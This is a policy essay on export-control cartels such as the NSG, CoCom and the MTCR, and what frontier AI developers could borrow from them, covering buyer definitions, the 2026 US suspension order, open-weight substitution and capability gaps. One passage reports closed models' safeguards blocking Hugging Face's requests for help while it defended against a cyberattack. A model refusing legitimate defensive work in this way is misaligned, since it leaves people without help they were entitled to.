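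The parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted Colombia from their trade ban after it had shown that it already met the treaty's controls. The NSG exempted India even though India did not meet the group's condition. This was arguably still worthwhile, since it brought more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also showed other countries that a nuclear-armed outsider with powerful friends could get the rule changed.

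Pakistan also has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had no exemption, but China still sold it reactors. China had joined the NSG in 2004, and argued that an older agreement with Pakistan allowed it to keep supplying them. The United States disputed this, but the group cannot stop a member's sale, and China has since completed four more reactors in Pakistan.

China's argument did not depend on the NSG's exemption for India, but the exemption weakened the objection that members should not supply a country with uninspected military facilities. A defender of the exemption could reply that India had a much better export record than Pakistan, where Khan had built his network. That may justify treating the two countries differently, but it replaces a clear condition with a judgement about which governments to trust.

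A member can also loosen a rule without asking for an exemption. MTCR members have agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In July 2020 the United States decided to treat such drones as less sensitive if they fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, partly to increase sales, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, a US official defends the change by saying that a presumption of denial "is not a prohibition". The official was right about the wording, and other members could use the same argument for their own sales.

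### Whether the groups delayed anyone

It is hard to tell how much sooner or later buyers would have succeeded under different rules. The Toshiba case produced some of the most specific estimates. One Pentagon official said that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. If that is roughly right, CoCom's controls had been denying the Soviet Union something valuable.

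But other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the people making them had their own interests. In *The Toshiba Case*, a CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more money for submarines. The Soviet Union was also improving its submarines in other ways, so the new propellers do not account for all of the lost American advantage.

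Some broader evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared weapons programmes that began before and after 1970. All seven earlier programmes succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Export controls grew over the same period, but Hymans mainly blames poor management by the governments running the later programmes. Matthew Kroenig's statistical study *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This suggests that withholding help matters, although suppliers may have chosen to help countries that were already likely to succeed.

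It is hard to tell whether export controls work, because supplier groups concentrate on the countries they worry about most. A country that gets the technology anyway may still have been delayed by ten years, and one that never gets it may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to exports. Counting refused licences doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since the count leaves out companies that never applied and buyers that went elsewhere.

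Supporters of these groups can reply that delay and extra cost are successes. One French official told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was useful because it acted as a "brake" on technology transfer. Libya is probably the best case for this view. It received its first 20 assembled centrifuges from Khan's network in 1997, Mishra (2006) writes, and more than six years later it still had no working enrichment plant. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency described its nuclear programme as at a very early stage. Libya had to rely on middlemen and on workshops in several countries. Before they could deliver everything, Western governments found the shipment and Libya's leader decided to give up the programme.

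Pakistan shows the limits of the argument. Controls may have slowed Khan's purchases for the Pakistani programme, but Pakistan still got the bomb, and the contacts he had made as a buyer helped him become a supplier. Delay is most useful when the states imposing the controls use the extra time, such as by building defences or negotiating, or when the buyer's plans are likely to change.

Blocking only some sales can still be worthwhile when a leak does enough damage. Toshiba Machine's two sales brought in about $28 million, while the lowest estimate of the damage to the United States was $1 billion, about 36 times as much. At that ratio, a rule that blocked one such sale in ten would be worth having even if it also cost exporters a good deal of harmless business.

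### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers could copy the rule against undercutting without giving one another a veto. Suppose developer A refuses to sell to a company it suspects of buying for a foreign military. A notifies developers B and C, and they agree to consult A before selling to the company. If A explains that the company gave a false address, B will probably refuse too. If A was only worried about unpaid bills, B can make the sale. This would restrict competition less than a joint refusal, though the developers would still have to tell their rivals about customers.

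Developers could also borrow the MTCR's condition on replicas. If a contract only forbids a customer to resell access to a model, the customer could still train a similar model on the outputs and sell that. A condition on replicas and derivatives would cover the similar model too, but the developer would have to prove that it was trained on those outputs.

The biggest difference is that supplier groups restrict mostly physical goods. A 220-tonne milling machine has to travel by ship, and an inspector who knows what to look for can count its axes. The parts for Libya filled five containers. A copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives or can be sent over the internet, so a customs officer would have little chance of finding it.

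Hosted access crosses borders just as easily, but the seller keeps more control than Toshiba Machine had. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install the first four machines. After that, neither company could switch them off. An AI developer that discovered a similar deception could close the account the same day, although it could not take back what the customer had already learned.

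Supplier groups also began with few sellers. Seven governments started the NSG, and the United States was the preferred or only supplier of many of the computers on CoCom's list. Even then, Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom and sold some of the goods on its lists. There are few frontier AI developers too, but a single outside developer that publishes its weights can supply any number of buyers, without the limit that factory capacity puts on an outside toolmaker's sales.

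The governments in supplier groups can fine exporters, stop their sales and send their executives to prison. In CoCom's early years, the United States could also use aid to put pressure on its allies. Its aid to Western Europe was worth about $6.3 billion in 1949, more than three times Western Europe's trade with the East, and from 1951 countries that sold embargoed goods risked losing US aid under a new law. AI developers have no comparable power over one another. They could expel a member that cheated or perhaps sue it, but only a government could order a company to suspend its models, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in 2026.

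Developers might at least be good at catching one another breaking the pledge. French and German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched their foreign competitors for illegal sales, for purely commercial reasons. Toshiba Machine noticed when a rival apparently took an order it had refused, but it responded by selling illegally too. A developer that lost a customer this way would be more likely to report the rival if it expected the other members to act.

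## Which buyers count as outsiders

A rule against undercutting works only if the members agree on whom to refuse. If developer A turns away every Chinese-owned company and developer B turns away only customers located in China, B can follow its own rule and still sell to a company that A has refused.

Members can define an outside buyer by where it is, who owns it, which terms it has accepted or how it uses the product. Each definition will admit some buyers the members meant to keep out and exclude some they would have been happy to serve. For example, refusing a Chinese-owned company with a clean audit is a mistake if the pledge is meant to spread safety terms, but may be correct if it is meant to deny China the model.

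### Location

Sellers can most easily check the country a customer connects or pays from. OpenAI supports API use only in the countries and territories on its published list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may suspend accounts used from an unsupported country, and it blocks customers whose payment method comes from one.

Software can cheaply check which country a customer is in at every login, but the seller learns little else about the customer this way. A subscriber from a supported country can lose access on a trip abroad and may keep seeing the error after returning home. OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cookies if that happens. The test also excludes every hospital and student in an unsupported country, whatever they want the model for, but admits people there who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear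 to be somewhere else. Some users in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*.

Companies can get around a location rule more openly by setting up a subsidiary in another country. The Atlantic Council found that spyware vendors did this systematically between 1992 and 2024. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, set up a company outside Israel to reach European customers when export controls hindered its sales. A buyer can also use a foreign subsidiary to get around limits on its purchases.

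### Ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and several other countries to any organisation controlled by owners in those countries, wherever it operates. It did so because, according to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those countries had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The ban includes organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

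Anthropic's reason is that countries like China can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies find it hard to resist wherever they operate. A rule based on a buyer's location does not address this.

Members would still have to agree on how to calculate ownership for the 50 per cent threshold. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 36 per cent of the Malaysian firm, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company controls the holding company and, through it, the Malaysian firm, so the firm counts as an outsider under the wider test of control. If a pledge gave only the percentage, A might refuse the firm while B accepted it.

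A rule based on ownership wrongly excludes a Chinese-owned hotel in Spain that wants a model to answer guests' emails. It wrongly admits a Singaporean consultancy that has no Chinese shareholders but does all its work for a Chinese arms maker. It also admits a European manufacturer whose main factory is in China, where officials may have many ways to pressure the company.

Sellers may not know who owns a buyer, either. The Atlantic Council notes that cross-border investment made the ultimate owners of spyware companies hard to trace, and it wants AI resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners. It also recommends tracking the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, because they can start again under a new company name.

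### Terms and conduct

In the original example, A, B and C exclude any buyer that has not accepted their safety terms. A dishonest buyer can sign terms that it does not intend to keep, much as Toshiba Machine filed a false licence application.

But some careful buyers can't agree to a developer's terms. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that this hurt the company with customers. A law firm that has promised to keep its clients' files confidential might have to refuse such a term even if it would never misuse the model. A small company might be unable to afford an audit.

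Sellers can instead admit nearly everyone and exclude customers for how they use the models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to use its models to help train a substitute. The ban covers writing training data, scoring another model's answers and choosing which examples to train on, and it applies even if somebody else trains the resulting model. A customer can comply wherever it is based and whoever owns it, including a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore.

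Under conduct rules, a seller can see misuse only after it starts serving a customer, and by then the customer may have what it wanted. These rules can also catch people who mean no harm. OpenAI's policies prohibit unsolicited safety testing, so a university researcher who probes a model for faults without asking first could lose access. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake. An appeal is much less useful to a company excluded under an ownership rule, since it usually can't deny who owns it.

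### A subsidiary in Singapore

The US Defense Department keeps the 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to China's military. The list restricts what the department may buy, and the Atlantic Council says private companies doing business with the US government must comply with it too. It does not stop American developers from selling AI services to the listed companies.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the list. Both developers confirmed the report, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The sales broke no US law. The export controls applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not a restricted location, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold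 AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

The United States has a stricter rule for the chips that run these models. Since 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China or to their subsidiaries in any country (Quartz, 2026). After officials restated the rule in May 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to identify a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send the chips to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, although the subsidiary could pay to use an American model without anyone needing a licence.

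The three developers treat such a subsidiary differently. The table combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules with what the companies told the Financial Times, as reported by the Atlantic Council and by Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

| Developer | Location | Chinese ownership | May the Singapore subsidiary buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sells in Singapore and Hong Kong | Accepts Chinese-owned customers there if they follow its terms, which ban distillation | Yes |
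| OpenAI | Sells in Singapore but not in mainland China or Hong Kong | Accepts some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce safeguards | Sometimes |
| Anthropic | Does not sell in mainland China or Hong Kong | Bans companies under Chinese control everywhere | No |

OpenAI defended its approach, telling the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation and reported the matter to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* says that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it. OpenAI's rule worked to the extent that the company noticed the suspected distillation and acted, but it is harder to know how much the users had already extracted from its models.

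Suppose a listed group based in China has a Singapore subsidiary that runs a shopping site and wants a model to answer customers' questions. The subsidiary passes a location test but fails an ownership test. Under a pledge based on safety terms, it gets access if it signs the terms, but the auditor would have to check more than the subsidiary's records, because staff at the parent company might be able to log in to its account. Under a conduct test, it has access until the seller sees something suspicious.

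For customer service, the members could reasonably sell the subsidiary an older model, limit the account to named staff in Singapore and close it if the requests stop looking like customer service. Those safeguards would offer little protection if the model were very good at breaking into computer networks, since a few useful answers could do lasting damage. Members that want to deny China dangerous capabilities would probably do best to use an ownership rule for their most dangerous models and a conduct rule for the others.

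They could also use the 1260H list instead of judging owners themselves. But the Pentagon uses the list mainly to guide its own purchases, and Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious". If Alibaba won, its subsidiaries would immediately stop counting as outside buyers, even though neither their business nor their owner had changed.

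### The dispute over ownership rules

Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Biden administration official, thinks companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, whatever country they connect from. One practical argument for this is that a group can open a subsidiary in Singapore fairly easily, but finding new owners is a serious step. Under an ownership rule, the seller also doesn't have to guess whether a subsidiary's managers would disobey an order from their parent company.

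The burden falls largely on people who have done nothing wrong. The staff of the shopping site may be Singaporeans serving Singaporean customers. Anthropic can answer that it is not accusing any particular customer, because its rule is about what a government could force a company to do. That defence is fair for dangerous models but weaker when the customer could easily get a product at least as good elsewhere.

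Refused buyers may also buy from another supplier. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that Anthropic's ban would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Less than a year later, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they were serving the kind of customer Anthropic had banned, though these reports don't show that any particular customer had switched. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who follows the AI industry in China, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, partly because Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. If Cook was right, the ban also had less effect on those groups than it appeared to.

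Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that some Chinese companies kept using Claude, in some cases through subsidiaries that the rule was meant to exclude. In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including those incorporated abroad.

A joint pledge would stop excluded companies from switching from one member to another, but it would give them more reason to buy from Chinese developers. A government that sees American companies cut off some of its country's employers because of their shareholders may also start to wonder how reliable those suppliers are.

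### The order against all foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government treated a far broader group as outsiders than any developer had. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

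CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide to make sure it complied. A developer with very many users generally doesn't know their citizenship and can't reliably infer it from their location, since an account in Texas may belong to a Canadian and one in Paris to an American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

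Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could also have used. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a competitor.

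Some of the excluded users were defending allied countries against cyberattacks. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and said they offered significant benefits for this work as well as serious risks. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it shut out foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models for defence.

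Chinese developers quickly used the episode to advertise. Knowledge Atlas, also known as z.ai, released a new open model and declared that nobody should be able to withdraw frontier intelligence from its users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day. Investors may have been responding mostly to the new model, and the order did not last long enough to show whether any country would change suppliers because of it.

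The government soon narrowed the order. On June 26 Reuters reported that officials would let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted US organisations from June 28. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. The Indian Express (2026) quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions depended on a customer's nationality, so the government relied on Anthropic to monitor its customers' activity.

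### Lists of admitted buyers

The government briefly used a list of buyers to accept, instead of a class of buyers to refuse, when it let in selected organisations first. The choice matters most for buyers that nobody has examined. A newly formed shell company, for example, can buy from a seller that refuses only listed companies until somebody adds it to the list, but it can't buy from a seller that serves only approved companies.

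The better default depends on how harmful it is to wrongly serve a buyer compared with wrongly refusing one. If wrongly serving a buyer is a thousand times as harmful, members should refuse any buyer that has more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. They can rarely be that confident that a stranger is safe, so they need to check buyers before serving them. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, members should refuse only buyers that are more likely than not to be dangerous, and a list of barred companies may be enough.

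This helps explain why developers use lists of admitted users for models with strong hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, so its list can include the kind of foreign defenders that the June order shut out. OpenAI's counterpart is called Daybreak. In June 2026 OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of trusted partners at the Trump administration's request, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026).

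A list of approved buyers wrongly excludes most of the people who could use the model well. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need to find its faults as urgently as a bank does, but is less likely to know anyone at the model's developer. The list can also let in the wrong people, because a trusted organisation may have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account.

Whoever writes the list also gains considerable power. An organisation missing from it may never learn whether anyone considered it or why they left it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers. If developers wrote a joint list, they would be picking one another's customers.

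Members could reduce these problems by publishing the conditions for getting on the list, letting any buyer apply and giving reasons for a refusal. They could also approve a particular use rather than an entire organisation. OpenAI already does this with exceptions to its usage policies, each of which covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A bank approved to use a model to search its own network for weaknesses would have to apply again before offering the same service to its clients.

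## Supply from sellers outside the pledge

A buyer that the members refuse will usually look for another supplier. When these buyers turn to sellers outside the pledge, the leakage is called substitution. The damage to the pledge depends on how much more those sellers can supply and how good their product is.

### How much of the withheld supply comes back

Suppose outside buyers purchase Q units of a product each year, S from outside sellers and the rest, Q − S, from members. The members then stop selling to them. The buyers compete for what the outside sellers have, and the price rises by a proportion p (0.1 for a rise of 10 per cent).

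The higher price leads outside sellers to produce more. Their supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. They started at S units, so they add e × S × p. The higher price also leads buyers to do without some of what they used to buy. Their demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which they cut purchases for each 1 per cent rise, so they give up d × Q × p. The price stops rising when the extra output and the forgone purchases together equal the amount that the members withheld:

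Q − S = eSp + dQp

The outside sellers' part of this is eSp. Dividing it by the total gives R, the share of the withheld supply that they replace:

R = eSp / (eSp + dQp) = eS / (eS + dQ)

The price rise cancels out. The result is exact if supply and demand are straight lines and e and d are their elasticities at the original price.

Let Q be 100, e be 2 and d be 0.5. If outside sellers start with 20 units, the members withhold 80. Then eS is 40 and dQ is 50, so outside sellers replace 40/90, or about 44 per cent, of the withheld supply. The price rises by 89 per cent, and the buyers get about 56 units instead of 100. If outside sellers start with 60 units, the members withhold 40. Then eS is 120, and outside sellers replace 120/170, or about 71 per cent, of the withheld supply. The price rises by 24 per cent, and the buyers get about 88 units.

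Members can lower S by recruiting more sellers, but they have little influence over e. When the price rises, a factory with idle machines can increase output a lot, while one already running day and night hardly can. The last two rows of the table show how much this difference matters when outside sellers start with only 20 units.

| Outside sellers' first sales (S) | Supply elasticity (e) | Price rise | Share replaced (R) |
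|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 89% | 44% |
| 60 | 2 | 24% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 148% | 7% |
| 20 | 20 | 18% | 89% |

The formula probably understates replacement somewhat. Members that have lost their outside customers may cut prices for buyers inside the agreed group. Some of those buyers would then switch to members from outside sellers, leaving the outside sellers with more to sell to the buyers that members refused.

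### Models that anyone can download

A developer that sells only hosted access needs computing power for each additional user. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An outside seller with no spare chips could not quickly take on many of the customers refused by pledge members, so its supply elasticity would be low.

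A developer that publishes its weights doesn't have this limit, since another download costs it almost nothing. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. That is far too much for a home computer, but a company can run the model on rented machines or pay a hosting firm to run it.

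Moonshot has kept some control over the hosting firms. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its licence requires a company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. A buyer that runs the model for its own staff doesn't need one.

The supply elasticity of a published model is therefore very high, at least where chips are available to rent, and R is close to 100 per cent. The software company that refused A's audit can get as many answers as before from a different model.

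Josep Bori of the data company GlobalData raised this problem in May 2024, when the US government was considering curbs on exports of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). He questioned how effective the curbs could be while the industry was moving towards open models (Verdict's *will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*).

Many businesses have since moved to open models even though no one refused to serve them. The Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the share is probably much lower among businesses in general. But these customers would also find it easiest to leave a developer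 that joined a pledge.

@IT also reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open GLM model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. The closed models' developers had refused a type of request rather than a customer, but Hugging Face switched suppliers as a refused customer would.

### The gap in months

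Even if outside buyers can get as much AI as they want, a pledge can still deny them the best AI. One way to measure the gap in quality is to count the months since the members' best model was only as good as the best non-member model is today.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far behind open models were on 3 December, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American developer, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

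The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports how far open models trail the closed frontier on Epoch AI's own index. It gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is wider for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

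AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first estimate for hacking ability in July. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates for hacking use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open models behind by |
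|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Amazon Ergo) | About 6 months |

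These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. On that basis, Kimi K3.1 Pro could be nearer six months behind. But according to the same analysis, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms to keep their questions secret, and those firms may run the models badly.

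A gap measured in months can also understate the difference in scores. Epoch AI's May study found an average gap of four months and 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. The mismatch may arise partly because scores jump when new models are released, so the first closed model to beat a given score often beats it by a wide margin.

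### Which gap a buyer faces

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but the best model available outside the pledge could be a closed one that its developer sells to anyone. In April 2026, the best open model in Epoch AI's data was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly more five months earlier. But Meta had just released a closed model, Muse Spark, with 155.1 points, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The margins of error are larger than these differences, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had made a pledge that spring and Meta had stayed out, the buyers they refused might have been about two months behind instead of five.

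Some buyers can't use the best outside model. A defence contractor that isn't allowed to run Chinese software would have to choose Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by Raschka's measure its gap would be about six months instead of three. If Amazon joined the pledge, it would have to stop publishing the weights of any model the pledge covered.

A three-month gap puts little pressure on the software company. If it refuses the audit, it gets a model about as good as the best one on sale in September, and it can switch to a better one when the next open model appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. According to @IT's summary, the research firm RedMonk thinks open models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026. Once open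 models are good enough, being behind the frontier matters much less to a buyer with ordinary needs.

The gap is more useful to members that want to deny outsiders a dangerous ability. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others have the same abilities without the safeguards. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws if people install the fixes promptly. But outside models can already do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

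Some outside sellers limit dangerous abilities in their models. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre, the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the ability back in. But it means that a buyer refused under the pledge may find a good substitute model for writing software more easily than one for attacking it.

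### Whether refusals strengthen rivals

Refused customers may also help outside sellers catch up, because they bring money and their complaints show a developer what to fix. Other customers may leave before anyone refuses them. After the US order that suspended Anthropic's models in June, the Indian lawyer Thomas Vallianeth told Business Standard that company boards would treat access to models as a supply-chain risk and buy from more than one region.

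Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers was expected to cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business. China's six leading AI developers reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American companies that make training data (Dagher (2026), *America Must Protect Its Training Data*). If all of that business had gone to those developers, it could have paid for a good part of the data.

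Chinese developers probably received much less. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines pays the developer nothing, and one that uses a hosting firm pays mainly the host. Chinese developers also had most of their home market already, since China blocks American AI services, as Lohn (2026) points out in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. Most of the new business a pledge sent them would therefore come from other countries, where Lohn thinks their free models already undercut American sales and weaken American leverage.

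Money also helps a developer only if the developer can buy what it lacks, and Chinese developers mainly lack computing power. The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI's very rough estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 25 times as much. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, partly through more efficient designs and, according to their American rivals, partly through distillation.

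The shortage is getting worse. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Moonshot and others had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and that those chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, starting at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

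*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the likely effects, citing unnamed people close to the companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation.

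According to the same report, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. A company ready to spend that much was presumably not short of money. Extra revenue from refused customers would have helped it little in the short run, though over several years that revenue could pay for Chinese chips and help their makers improve. On the headline figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Nvidia's Rubin performs about 25 times as many operations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. The magazine expects the gap between Chinese and Western models to grow to as much as nine months.

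For now, the limits on Chinese sellers' computing power probably matter more than the extra customers. But these limits depend on US chip policy, and the members of a pledge could lose their protection if that policy changed. The limits also don't apply to sellers outside China. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, and so can Mistral, a French developer that released the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time as Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro (PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). If a pledge sent Amazon and Mistral many new customers, they could use the revenue to build better models much faster than Chinese sellers could.

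Governments could also stop buyers from using models from sellers outside the pledge. In late July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, @IT reports. Google and OpenAI signed within a day. Two of the companies most likely to join a pledge have therefore publicly defended open models, which would weaken it.

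### Beijing's proposed controls

The Chinese government may reduce outside supply for its own reasons. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both closed and open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, and any limits might apply only to future models.

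On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would require an export licence for the core technology of a large model, including the weights, if the model passed any one of three thresholds. These are 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had passed the first threshold and only four, including Kimi K3, that had passed the second. The third could cover many more because the draft does not name the rankings that count.

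The ministry's stated reasons resemble those of American developers. A spokesperson cited the danger that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the draft has large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

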